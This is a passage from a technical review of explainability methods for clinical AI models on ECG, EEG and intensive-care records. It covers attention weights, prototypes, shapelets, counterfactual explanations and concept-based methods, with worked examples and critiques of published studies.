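where $\odot$ multiplies component by component, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability. Because the score is a sum, it splits into one contribution for each code in each visit:

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\; w \cdot (\beta_j \odot e_k)\; x_{j,k}$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if visit $j$ includes the code and 0 if it doesn't. The reverse order lets the weights of an old visit depend on everything that has happened since. In the usual order, the first visit would have the same $\beta$ whatever came later.

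For example, suppose a patient had a skin disorder and heart valve disease at an older visit and only the valve disease at a recent one. Let the vector for valve disease be (1.0, 0.5), the vector for the skin disorder (0.2, −0.2), $w$ = (2, 1) and $b$ = −3. The older visit has $\alpha$ = 0.2 and $\beta$ = (0.5, 0.5), and the recent visit has $\alpha$ = 0.8 and $\beta$ = (0.9, 0.4).

| Code | Visit | Calculation | Contribution |
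|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disorder | Older | 0.2 × (2 × 0.5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 × 0.2) | 0.02 |
| Valve disease | Older | 0.2 × (2 × 0.5 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Valve disease | Recent | 0.8 × (2 × 0.9 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.4 × 0.5) | 1.60 |

The contributions add up to 1.87. Adding $b$ gives −1.13, which is a risk of 24%.

Deleting the older visit raises the recent visit's $\alpha$ to 1, because the weights must add up to 1, and leaves its $\beta$ the same, because the backward pass starts there. The recent visit's contribution becomes 2.00 and the risk rises to 27%, although both deleted codes had positive contributions. The formula divides the score correctly, but it holds the attention weights fixed, so a doctor can't use it to work out what the risk would be without a code. The two recurrent networks that set the weights remain opaque.

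Choi and colleagues compared 3,884 patients who developed heart failure with 28,903 who did not, using codes from the preceding 18 months. RETAIN had an AUROC of 0.8705, almost the same as an ordinary recurrent network (0.8706). Logistic regression on counts of codes, which ignores their order, had an AUROC of 0.7900.

Choi and colleagues support the explanations with a single patient, whose heart codes contributed most to the prediction and skin codes little. Reversing the order of the visits cut the predicted risk from 24.7% to 9.0%, so the model uses the order. Adding two drugs for an irregular heartbeat to the original record lowered the predicted risk to 21.7% and shrank the contributions of the heart diagnoses at the last visit. This shows only how the model responds to drug codes, which may differ from how the drugs affect the patient, though Choi and colleagues take it as a sign that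 proper medication can reduce the patient's risk.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many papers are less careful than RETAIN and present attention weights alone as the explanation. In RETAIN, a visit with a large $\alpha$ can lower the predicted risk if its $\beta$ reverses the effect of the codes. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the use of attention weights as explanations in models of text. Two of its tasks used intensive-care discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, one to detect diabetes and the other to tell acute from chronic anaemia.

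Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention weights and gradients ranked words in a similar order of importance. On the two medical tasks, the average rank correlation (where 1 would mean the same order) was between 0.38 and 0.47 for a recurrent network, and between 0.68 and 0.81 for a simpler network that processed each word separately. Some of the simpler network's higher agreement results from holding the attention weights fixed when calculating the gradients, which makes each word's attention weight a factor in its own gradient. But the simpler network's attention weights also agreed better with the effect of deleting words, a comparison without this problem.

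They then changed the attention weights directly, without changing the rest of the network. In one film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". A different set highlighted "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. For many documents, they found very different weights that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. They argue that a heatmap of the original weights is then misleading, since another heatmap fits the prediction equally well. Changing the weights did change the predictions for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in the summary are almost enough to determine the diagnosis. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Serrano and Smith also altered attention weights and found that the weights often failed to identify the parts most important to the prediction.

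Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the altered weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each document, which makes it easy to reach the same output when a model turns a long document into a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a heatmap can be a valid explanation without being the only one.

For a stricter test, they trained complete networks to match the original network's predictions while attending to different words. On the diabetes task, such a network was as accurate as the original. Its predictions differed from the original's by 0.015 on average, and its attention differed by 0.41 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Properly trained models can therefore make nearly the same predictions with different attention, though the difference in attention was less extreme than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

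Wiegreffe and Pinter next used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word without its context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives the simpler network's F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Attention weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
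| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 |

On the diabetes task, the original attention clearly carried information that the alternative had lost. The alternative worked just as well on the anaemia task. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the alternative being closer to the original on that task. However, the words that help a second network are not necessarily the ones the first network relied on, so this is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

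Attention also depends on the random seed used in training. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their seed, and the networks' attention varied considerably for patients without diabetes, which makes sense if no particular word signals that a patient doesn't have the disease. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found attention especially unstable on the same diabetes task.

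Both sides' results fit the view that attention carries some information about which inputs matter but does not measure how much each one contributes. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* gives the same warning for medical models. There is more reason to trust attention in RETAIN than in the recurrent text models because RETAIN keeps the visits separate, but neither side tested it.

### Weighting attention by gradients

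A transformer has many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, called heads. An older method, rollout, averages the heads' weights in each layer, then multiplies the averaged tables across layers. The result is the same whichever diagnosis the user asks about.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, instead weight each attention value by its effect on the chosen output. For layer $b$ they calculate

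$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\big(0,\; \nabla A_h^{(b)} \odot R_h^{(b)}\big)$$

and multiply the results for all layers:

$$C = \bar{A}^{(1)}\,\bar{A}^{(2)}\cdots\bar{A}^{(B)}$$

Here $\nabla A_h^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to the attention values in head $h$, and $R_h^{(b)}$ is the relevance that a variant of LRP assigns to each of those values. The identity matrix $I$ represents the connection that carries each element past the attention step unchanged. The transformer makes its prediction from a special summary element, and that element's row of $C$ is the map. If a head attends strongly to a lactate result but changing that attention wouldn't change the risk score, the gradient is zero and the head adds nothing to the map for that result.

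Because the method sets negative values to zero, its map can't show evidence against a diagnosis. The method also requires access to the model's internals, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes. It is a post-hoc method that uses attention, and it doesn't make the transformer itself easier to understand.

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on photographs and text. Fan and colleagues tested it on hospital records and found it more faithful than Integrated Gradients in four of six comparisons. They suggest adding attention to recurrent models to make them easier to explain. They did this with StageNet, a recurrent model of health risk, and report no loss of performance. The AUROC for predicting deaths fell slightly, from 0.958 to 0.944, while the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.687 to 0.696. The F1 score for diabetic ketoacidosis, a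 dangerous complication of diabetes, fell from 0.17 to 0.06. Both F1 scores are poor, but the drop is hard to reconcile with the claim of no loss.

### Prototypes

Prototype models predict from a new recording's resemblance to a few stored cases. They usually compare the network's internal representations, so the designer must find a way to display the stored cases. *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (2019) learned ten prototypes for detecting a slow heartbeat and displayed each as the nearest real trace, which is only an approximation if the two are some distance apart. Many later models replace each prototype with the representation of a real training example, so that the displayed example matches what the model stores.

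ProtoPMed-EEG, a model by Barnett and colleagues, compares 50-second EEG recordings from intensive care with prototypes to sort them into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". A network converts each recording into a list of 1,275 numbers, and the model uses the angle between this list and each prototype's list to measure their similarity. To score a class, it multiplies each similarity by the prototype's weight for that class and adds up the results. A similarity of 0.9 to a seizure prototype with a weight of 2 would add 1.8 to the seizure score. Some prototypes belong to two classes, because many real patterns fall between a seizure and something milder. Barnett and colleagues chose prototypes only from recordings with at least 20 expert votes.

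ProtoPMed-EEG had an AUROC of 0.87 for seizures and between 0.80 and 0.96 for the other classes. It did significantly better than SPaRCNet, an unconstrained network, on seizures and the four seizure-like patterns. ProtoPMed-EEG started from SPaRCNet's weights, so further training may account for some of the gain, but the prototypes evidently did not reduce accuracy. The average AUROC was 0.91 at the first hospital and 0.85 at a second. In a small reader study, clinicians classified more recordings correctly with the model's help.

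The claim of perfect fidelity is true only of the final sum, because the network that decides what counts as similar is still opaque. A doctor who sees two matching EEGs must guess whether they match because of the shape of the discharges, their frequency or an artefact in both recordings. For example, a prototype model trained on the ECGs to which Pahde and colleagues added static noise could match two traces because of the noise, while a cardiologist might notice only that both had tall QRS complexes.

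Showing a smaller part of the recording would leave less to guess, but it isn't always appropriate. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), a model that detects epileptic discharges between seizures, uses whole EEGs as prototypes because the meaning of one channel depends on the others. Its 108 prototypes cover nine levels of agreement among experts. A doctor can therefore see that a recording resembles cases on which the experts were evenly split, which a single probability doesn't show.

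### Separating the shape of a heartbeat from the rhythm

Earlier ECG prototypes often covered single heartbeats. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019), for example, produced 23 such prototypes, which two cardiologists checked. Cutting a recording into beats removes the rhythm, so *ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses separate branches for different kinds of evidence. Two physicians divided the 71 labels of PTB-XL among the branches: 16 that depend on rhythm, 52 that depend on the shape of the waves, and 3 for conditions that affect the whole recording, such as abnormal blood salt levels.

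The rhythm and whole-recording branches compare complete ten-second ECGs. The shape branch slides each prototype along the recording and calculates the similarity

$$S(z,p) = a\,\frac{z \cdot p}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

between the prototype $p$ and the network's representation $z$ of each window, where $a$ is a scaling constant. It then averages the five highest similarities. A single abnormal beat may match in only two or three overlapping windows, in which case the average dilutes it.

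The training loss pulls each ECG towards a prototype that shares one of its diagnoses and pushes it away from prototypes that share none. Another term in the loss keeps the prototypes distinct. Patients often have several heart conditions at once, so Sethi and colleagues add a term that lets prototypes stay close when their diagnoses commonly occur together and pushes the others apart.

The model's accuracy is reported to be competitive with that of the best black-box models, but its explanations are still coarse. A window covers about 0.94 seconds, nearly a whole heartbeat at 60 beats a minute, so a match can't single out the ST segment. The first layer of the shape branch also combines all twelve leads, so a match doesn't show which leads mattered.

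xECGArch, which Goettling and colleagues presented in 2024, separates the same two kinds of evidence without prototypes. According to Sethi and colleagues, it detects atrial fibrillation from a single lead with two convolutional networks, one for short-term features such as the shape of a wave and one for long-term features such as the rhythm. This design can show which time scale supports a diagnosis. A network that covers several beats can also respond to the shape of each beat, however, so a high score from the long-term network doesn't prove that the rhythm was responsible. The features inside both networks stay opaque, and xECGArch relies on post-hoc attribution maps to explain them.

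### Shapelets

Shapelets avoid hidden representations by comparing the signals themselves. A shapelet is a short stretch of signal, $s$, with $L$ samples, that helps to tell classes apart. Its distance from a recording $x$ is the distance at the best-matching position:

$$d(s,x) = \min_t \sum_{i=1}^{L} (x_{t+i} - s_i)^2$$

A simple classifier, such as a short decision tree, then uses the distances. For the shapelet 0, 1, 0, a recording that contains 0, 1, 0 anywhere has a distance of 0, and one whose closest stretch is 0, 0.5, 0 has a distance of 0.25. A doctor can lay the shapelet over the trace and check the match.

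Taking the minimum distance allows a shapelet to match an event whenever it occurs, but discards when and how often it matched. The basic version therefore can't represent the irregular spacing of beats in atrial fibrillation unless one shapelet spans several beats. It also treats a wave of the right shape as a poor match if the wave lasts slightly longer than the shapelet. When a short decision tree makes the prediction from these distances, a reader can follow every step, although it may be unclear why training selected a particular shape. ShapeX lacks this advantage because it uses its shapes to explain a separate black-box network.

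### A linear model for each patient

Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-IMN*, try to combine a deep network with a linear equation on the raw signal. A convolutional network receives the ECG $X$ and produces a weight for every sample in every lead, along with a constant $b$. The score is

$$z = \sum_{c,t} W_{c,t}(X)\,X_{c,t} + b(X)$$

and the contribution of each sample is its weight times its voltage. They trained separate models to distinguish four groups of heart disease from normal recordings in PTB-XL. At 100 samples a second, the version with a single equation had an AUROC of 0.9631 for heart attacks, compared with 0.9699 for an ordinary convolutional network. The gap was below 0.01 for the other three groups as well. At 500 samples a second it widened to 0.017 for heart attacks.

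Thambawita and colleagues call these explanations faithful by design. But the weights change with the ECG, so the model isn't linear in the usual sense. Suppose there is one input, $x$, and the network sets its weight equal to $x$, so the score is $z = x^2$. At $x = 3$ the weight is 3. If the weight stayed fixed, raising $x$ by 0.1 would add 0.3 to the score, but it actually adds 0.61 because the weight rises too.

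A more serious problem is that an equation of this form can reproduce any black box. Let $g(X)$ be the score from any network at all, and set

$$W_{c,t}(X) = \frac{g(X)\,X_{c,t}}{\sum_{c',t'} X_{c',t'}^2}, \qquad b(X) = 0$$

The equation then returns exactly $g(X)$, and each sample's contribution is proportional to the square of its voltage. Although the contributions would add up exactly, the map would highlight the tall waves regardless of what the black box had relied on.

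Training penalizes large weights, which is meant to keep the maps sparse, but this doesn't remove the problem. For a given score produced through the weights, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the tallest sample. The model can avoid the penalty entirely by producing the score through the constant $b(X)$, which the network calculates from the whole ECG but the map doesn't show. The trained model may do neither. Comparing the size of $b(X)$ with the rest of the score would show how much of each prediction the map leaves out.

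## Counterfactual explanations of signals and patient records

A counterfactual changes a feature of the signal, such as a T wave, and shows the new prediction, whereas an attribution map only marks the feature. Arends and colleagues name counterfactuals and inherently interpretable models as possible alternatives to attribution maps.

### The nearest input that changes the prediction

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the recording, $y'$ the prediction the user wants to see and $d$ a measure of distance. The search looks for

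$$\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, credit Wachter and colleagues with popularising the idea in 2017. That version minimises a weighted sum instead:

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell\big(f(x'),y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x,x')$$

The first term shrinks as the prediction approaches the target, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the altered input closer to the original.

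This works well for a table with a few columns, but on an ECG $d$ usually compares the two traces sample by sample. Suppose a patient's PR interval is 220 ms, which means first-degree atrioventricular block, and the counterfactual shortens it to 180 ms, below the 200 ms limit. A cardiologist sees one change, but in the data the QRS complex, the ST segment and the T wave all move 40 ms earlier, which is 20 samples at 500 samples a second. Unless the pause before each later beat grows by 40 ms, the shifts add up, and the tenth QRS complex arrives 400 ms early.

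For example, suppose the QRS complex is a triangle 1 mV tall and 80 ms wide. Moving it by 40 ms gives a sum of squared differences of about 20, while erasing it gives only 13. By this measure, an ECG with no ventricular activation is closer to the patient's than one with a slightly shorter PR interval.

Noise can produce a counterfactual even closer to the original. If each of the 60,000 values in a ten-second ECG changes by 0.001 mV in the direction that lowers the score, the squared changes sum to 0.06. With an average sensitivity of 0.05 per millivolt for each value, the score falls by 3, enough to lower the probability from 82% to 18%. Nobody could see the difference between the two traces. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* describes such results as adversarial noise and restricts the search to the region selected by an attribution mask.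 This rules out noise elsewhere, but a mask covering only the PR interval would also rule out the shift in this example, because the shift changes samples after that interval.

Dynamic time warping, a distance that stretches one trace to fit the other, has the opposite fault. Both the 40 ms shift and a 100 ms shift add almost nothing to the distance. Measuring distance on clinical features avoids both problems, since only the PR interval differs. *Interpretable ECG Analysis for Myocardial Infarction Detection through Counterfactuals* (2023) builds its counterfactuals on features extracted from the ECG, and two cardiologists evaluated the findings. However, such a counterfactual can only reveal reliance on features that somebody chose to measure.

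### Borrowing from a real recording

Native Guide starts from the most similar recording in another class, called the nearest unlike neighbour. It copies an important stretch of that recording into the original, often using an attribution method to choose the stretch. The copied wave has a realistic shape because it comes from a real recording, but it may not fit the signal around it. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) therefore aligns the R peaks before copying. Three cardiology experts interviewed as part of its evaluation gave positive preliminary feedback.

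Native Guide handles mainly single-channel signals. CoMTE extends the idea to several channels by looking for the smallest set of channels to replace. *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) applied an updated version of CoMTE to a convolutional network that recognises six heart conditions in twelve-lead ECGs. The replacement segments came from similar normal recordings in a training set of 345,779 ECGs. On 149 test recordings that the network called abnormal, replacing an average of 2.93 segments was enough to change the prediction to normal. The paper contrasts this number with the thousands of scores that SHAP produces, but the two counts aren't comparable because one segment contains many samples.

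Seven clinicians then rated how much the counterfactuals made the diagnostic criteria more apparent, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The mean rating was 3.69, and it was highest for right bundle branch block (4.04) and lowest for sinus bradycardia (3.11), a slow but regular heartbeat. The paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports selecting 47 ECGs but describes 60 questionnaire items, and it reports seven raters but its acknowledgements list nine clinicians, one of them a co-author. The clinicians didn't rate any other type of explanation, so the result doesn't show whether they would prefer counterfactuals to heatmaps.

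For four ECGs, more than half of the ratings were "slightly misleading" or worse. One counterfactual contained flat stretches from a poor recording. Another removed left bundle branch block but disturbed the PR interval, so the "normal" ECG showed atrioventricular block. In the other two, the heart still beat about 50 times a minute, which is too slow to be normal. A doctor would reasonably call these two misleading, but they may be faithful to the network. They show that it can classify an ECG as normal at that heart rate, which a developer would want to know.

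### Generating an altered trace

GCX, a method from the company Medical AI, generates complete new ECGs with StyleGAN2, a generative network first developed for images. For each original ECG, it produces one version that raises the output of the model being explained and one that lowers it. It can therefore also explain models that estimate a number instead of predicting a class.

*Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework* (Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2024) tested GCX on eight models. Six estimated simple features, namely the heights of the P, R and T waves, the PR interval, the time between beats and its variability. These features serve as a check because the correct change is known in advance. The counterfactuals changed each one in the right direction. The other two models estimated blood potassium and detected atrial fibrillation. The data came from PTB-XL and the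 larger MIMIC-IV collection, which has 238,262 ECGs from 104,804 patients.

Raising the potassium estimate produced taller T waves, longer PR intervals and wider QRS complexes, all textbook signs of high potassium. It did not produce the slow rhythms that high potassium can also cause. As the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.01 to 0.92, the P wave faded and the rhythm became irregular. A saliency map of the same model highlighted the P wave but not the change in rhythm.

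The evidence for these changes is mostly statistical. *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that every difference between original and counterfactual features was significant at p < 0.01. But even a trivial difference is significant with enough pairs, and the main text of the 2024 paper doesn't give the number of counterfactuals. Cardiologists weren't asked to rate them. All seven of that paper's authors were employees or founders of Medical AI. *CoFE* (Jang, Song and Jo, 2025), also from Medical AI, again uses atrial fibrillation and potassium as its case studies.

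A realistic counterfactual can also hide which features the model used. In real patients, tall T waves and wide QRS complexes tend to occur together when potassium is high, and a generator trained on real ECGs may learn to change them together. If the model used only the T wave, the counterfactual could still widen the QRS complex, and a cardiologist would find the result convincing. Restoring the original QRS complex and running the model again would show whether that change affected the model's output. The irregular wave shapes in Jang and Jo's atrial fibrillation example need the same check.

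Latent traversal makes the alteration in a compressed description of the ECG. An encoder $E$ turns the recording into a short list of numbers, the search moves that list a distance $\alpha$ in a direction $v$, and a decoder $D$ turns it back into a trace:

$$x' = D\big(E(x) + \alpha v\big)$$

Raising $\alpha$ step by step gives a series of ECGs in which one pattern gradually changes. In *A Novel Variational Autoencoder Framework for Explainable AI‐ECG*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues trained such an encoder and decoder on over 3 million ECGs to obtain continuous axes with clinical meaning. Schlegel and Seidl warn that latent variables are often hard to interpret. An axis may mix several features. Compression also loses detail. If the decoder smooths away a slight ST elevation, the elevation is missing even when $\alpha = 0$, so the edited ECGs should be compared with $D(E(x))$ rather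 than with the original trace.

### Four measures that conflict

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the prediction as intended. Closeness measures its total distance from the original, and sparsity measures how few samples or segments changed. A counterfactual is realistic if the altered trace could have come from a patient. The table compares four ways to turn the ECG with a PR interval of 220 ms into one that the model classifies as normal, assuming each succeeds.

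| Change | Closeness, sample by sample | Sparsity | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add invisible noise throughout | Very high | Very low | Poor: the noise exploits the model |
| Paste in a stretch from another patient | Moderate | High | Good within the stretch, doubtful at its edges |
| Move each QRS complex and T wave 40 ms earlier | Low | Low in samples, high in clinical features | Good |
| Substitute another patient's entire normal ECG | Low | None | Perfect, but it is a different patient |

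No choice of $\lambda$ removes these conflicts. Evolutionary methods such as TSEvo return several counterfactuals that balance the measures differently, but they need many more model runs.

Counterfactual methods do not always produce valid counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods on up to 100 cases from each of four small benchmark datasets. On one set of single heartbeats, Native Guide produced 28 invalid counterfactuals and AB-CF, which replaces segments, produced 40. On another set of heartbeats, all the counterfactuals from all four methods were valid. The valid counterfactuals were also highly sensitive to added random noise. A new recording of the same patient always differs slightly, so a counterfactual that fails under small variations provides little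 information about the patient's condition.

Realistic counterfactuals were easier to generate in early tests than they would be in a clinic. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) used 5,000 heartbeats from one patient with severe heart failure and stretched them all to the same length, so the training data contained no variation between patients and did not preserve the true PR intervals.

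### Necessary as well as sufficient

Many masking methods look for a part of the signal that is sufficient to preserve the prediction, but the model might make the same prediction without it. In the alarm example, neither heart rate of 120 is necessary, because the other is sufficient on its own.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, introduce TimePNS, a method that looks for both properties. Let $\hat{y}$ be the original prediction, $\hat{y}_{\text{keep}}$ the prediction when only the selected part remains, and $\hat{y}_{\text{remove}}$ the prediction when random values replace that part. The probabilities of sufficiency and necessity are

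$$PS = P(\hat{y}_{\text{keep}} = \hat{y} \mid \hat{y}_{\text{remove}} \neq \hat{y}), \qquad PN = P(\hat{y}_{\text{remove}} \neq \hat{y} \mid \hat{y}_{\text{keep}} = \hat{y})$$

In the alarm example, the two readings of 120 together are both sufficient and necessary. All four readings together are too, so the definitions alone don't exclude irrelevant readings. TimePNS therefore also penalises large masks and tests smaller pieces separately. It first learns a sufficient mask and a model of hidden factors that influence one another over time. It then changes one hidden factor at one moment, lets the effect spread to later moments, converts the result back to a signal and records how far the predicted probability falls. Factors that cause a large fall gain weight in the final mask.

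Ma and colleagues illustrate the idea with a heart attack that raises the ST segment in some leads and lowers it in the opposite ones. They suppose that either sign alone preserves the prediction, but that only removing the elevation changes it. These suppositions are hard to reconcile, because if the depression alone were enough, the prediction should stay the same without the elevation, unless something else in the ECG counted against a heart attack. A related weakness of changing one factor at a time is that when two signs can each support the prediction, removing either may have no effect, so both may look unnecessary.

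TimePNS had the highest area under the precision-recall curve on three synthetic datasets with known answers, scoring 0.75, 0.92 and 0.86 against best competing scores of 0.69, 0.90 and 0.83. In one example from a benchmark called Epilepsy, TimeX, TimeX++ and TimePNS each selected half of the signal, and each half preserved the prediction. Removing TimeX's half lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, so the remaining half was also sufficient for the prediction. Removing the halves selected by TimeX++ and TimePNS lowered confidence by 0.514 and 0.740. Ma and colleagues did not test the method on a clinical ECG collection or have clinicians review the explanations.

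### Patient records

In a hospital record, a counterfactual search can add or remove a code, change a laboratory value or move an event in time. Some edits are impossible for a real patient, who cannot become younger or undo an old heart attack. According to Schlegel and Seidl, CounTS separates factors that can change from those that can't.

A change at one time should also affect later entries. Chukwu and colleagues give the example of a person with type 2 diabetes who eats less carbohydrate at one meal. An ordinary search might change that entry but leave every later glucose reading unchanged. They suggest changing the meal, predicting its effect on the rest of the record, and then running the classifier again. This needs a second model to predict how the patient's body responds, and an error in that model can make the counterfactual wrong even if the classifier is explained correctly.

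Counterfactual explanations can also mislead when they change whether a test was recorded. In the earlier toy model of lactate, changing a result of 3 to a normal value lowers the risk score by only 0.1, while deleting the test lowers it by 0.4. If the patient's score is 0.2 above the alarm threshold, the smallest edit that turns off the alarm may be to delete the test. This describes the model correctly, but skipping the test would not help the patient.

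### Changing the prediction and helping the patient

A model counterfactual compares $f(x')$ with $f(x)$. The effect of a treatment on the risk of death is a different quantity:

$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{treat})) - P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{do not treat}))$$

Here $do$ means intervening to set the treatment rather than observing who received it. Estimating this difference requires a trial or strong causal assumptions, and querying the classifier provides neither. Chukwu and colleagues therefore distinguish explaining why the model gave one result instead of another from recommending what to do.

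Published examples blur the difference between changing a model's prediction and improving a patient's health. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* describes a hypothetical patient whose prediction would change to low risk if ST depression fell from 1.8 to 0.4 and LDL cholesterol fell by about 30 mg/dL. It presents both changes as goals for doctor and patient to discuss, if medically possible. But ST depression is a sign of poor blood supply to the heart, and reducing it on the trace would not open a narrowed artery. Trials have shown that lowering LDL cholesterol does reduce the risk of heart disease, but the classifier's prediction would have changed in the same way even if it did not.

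*A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* uses counterfactuals to advise people on preventing type 2 diabetes. Even when a recommended change is possible, whether it helps depends on how the person achieves it. A model that receives only a person's weight can make the same prediction whether they lost weight through exercise or because of an undiagnosed cancer.

Jang and colleagues suggest that GCX could generate a "healthy state" ECG for doctors to compare with a sick patient's ECG, much as they now use an earlier recording. But the generated ECG shows what would lower the model's score, so it may lack a harmless peculiarity the patient has always had, as well as the signs of disease. A recording made when the patient was well would include that peculiarity.

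## Clinical concepts and written explanations

A heatmap can highlight a T wave without showing whether its height, its shape or the length of the QT interval raised the model's score. A counterfactual shows a changed trace, but the reader still has to recognise the change and name it. Concept methods start with named clinical concepts, such as "long PR interval" or "shock".

### Concept activation vectors

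Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) looks for a named pattern inside a trained network. The researcher collects recordings that show the concept and a random set that don't, and runs both through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by the layer's activity. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the recordings with the concept, is the concept activation vector $v_C$. For each recording $x$ with the diagnosis of interest, the method then calculates how fast the diagnosis score $S$ would rise if the layer's activity $h(x)$ moved in that direction:

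$$D_C(x) = \nabla_h S\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of these recordings for which $D_C(x)$ is positive. If the slope is positive for 90 of 100 recordings, the score is 0.9. Only the sign of the slope counts, so 0.9 can reflect a strong effect or a barely detectable one. A score can also be high by chance. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023), which applies the method to brain recordings, therefore describes a final statistical test of scores from several training runs.

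The choice of concepts largely determines how informative the result can be. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) turns diagnostic rules into conditions on automatically measured ECG parameters. One such rule might be "PR interval above 200 ms". For each disease, it selects the rule that best matches the diagnosis. These rules are easy to understand and check, but a network that detects first-degree atrioventricular block accurately will almost inevitably respond to long PR intervals, so a high score is not surprising.

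The same is true of the atrial fibrillation detector that Jang and Jo examined, which responded most strongly to the concept "atrial fibrillation". Any working detector has to respond to whatever distinguishes ECGs with atrial fibrillation from other ECGs. Testing "missing P wave" and "irregular spacing between beats" as separate concepts would have been more informative, because a detector could use either one without the other.

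The vector can also represent something the researcher didn't intend. If most examples of a concept come from one hospital, the linear classifier may learn to recognise that hospital's recording equipment.

### Concept bottlenecks

TCAV analyzes a network that has already been trained, whereas a concept bottleneck model is built to predict from named concepts. One part of the model estimates the concepts from the recording, and a second part, often a simple equation, makes the prediction from those estimates alone.

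Suppose the first part of an ECG model estimates a 0.9 probability of ST elevation and a 0.2 probability of an inverted T wave, and the second part calculates

$$z = -2 + 3 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.2 = 0.9$$

This corresponds to a 71% probability of a heart attack. A cardiologist can correct the model's concepts, which a heatmap does not allow. For example, a cardiologist who sees that a loose electrode caused the apparent ST elevation can set that concept to 0, and the probability falls to 14%.

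However, the estimates may also encode information beyond the concepts they are named after. If training rewards only the final prediction and rough agreement with the concept labels, the network could output 0.9 for ST elevation in older patients and 0.8 in younger ones with the same trace. The second part of the network would then be using age through the ST elevation estimate. A bottleneck also can't use a sign that is missing from the concept list, which may reduce accuracy.

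Both methods need labelled examples. In intensive care, somebody would have to mark, hour by hour, when each of thousands of patients was in shock.

### Learning a dictionary of concepts from intensive-care records

Yeo and colleagues' Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder (TI-SAE) learns its concepts first and names them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that uses a small number of reusable patterns to rebuild the internal activity of the model being explained, without changing that model.

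The model represents each measurement as a vector $h_{t,v}$ for variable $v$ in hour $t$ of a 48-hour stay. TI-SAE has a dictionary of 1,280 patterns. For pattern $k$, the encoder calculates an activity for every hour:

$$A_{k,t} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_v o_{t,v}\,w_{k,v}\,(h_{t,v}\cdot d_k) + b_k\Big)$$

Here $o_{t,v}$ is 1 if there is a measurement and 0 otherwise, $d_k$ is the direction in the model's activity that the pattern responds to, and $b_k$ is a constant. The weights $w_{k,v}$ are zero for all but five variables, which keeps each pattern short enough to read.

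A small network then places up to four time windows, the "islands" of the name, on each pattern's activity. Each window is a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$:

$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A window centred on hour 24 with a width of 3 hours has a weight of 1 at hour 24, 0.61 at hour 27 and 0.14 at hour 30. TI-SAE keeps the 128 most active of the 5,120 possible windows. A decoder rebuilds the model's vectors from these 128, using at most three variables per pattern. Training also encourages each pattern to stay within one organ system.

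So far nothing has told TI-SAE which patterns matter to the prediction. A separate selector learns this by weighting the windows. If $z$ is the original model's score, $z_{\text{keep}}$ the score from the selected windows, $z_{\text{drop}}$ the score from the others and $z_{\text{full}}$ the score from all of them, the selector minimises

$$(z_{\text{keep}} - z)^2 + 0.1\,\max\big(0,\; 0.5 - c\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{drop}})\big)$$

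where $c$ is +1 or −1 depending on which outcome the model predicts. The first term favours windows that are sufficient for the prediction, and the second favours windows whose removal weakens it.

### Deletion tests of the dictionary

Yeo and colleagues used 28,626 intensive-care episodes from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from its successor, MIMIC-IV. They trained five types of model to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. The models predicted death well, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.87, but readmission poorly, at 0.61 to 0.65.

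The main deletion test replaced each top-ranked reading with the patient's nearest observed value of the same variable. The table gives the average change in the prediction as the share of readings replaced rose to one half, combined over all tasks and both datasets. Temporal saliency rescaling is a two-step gradient method.

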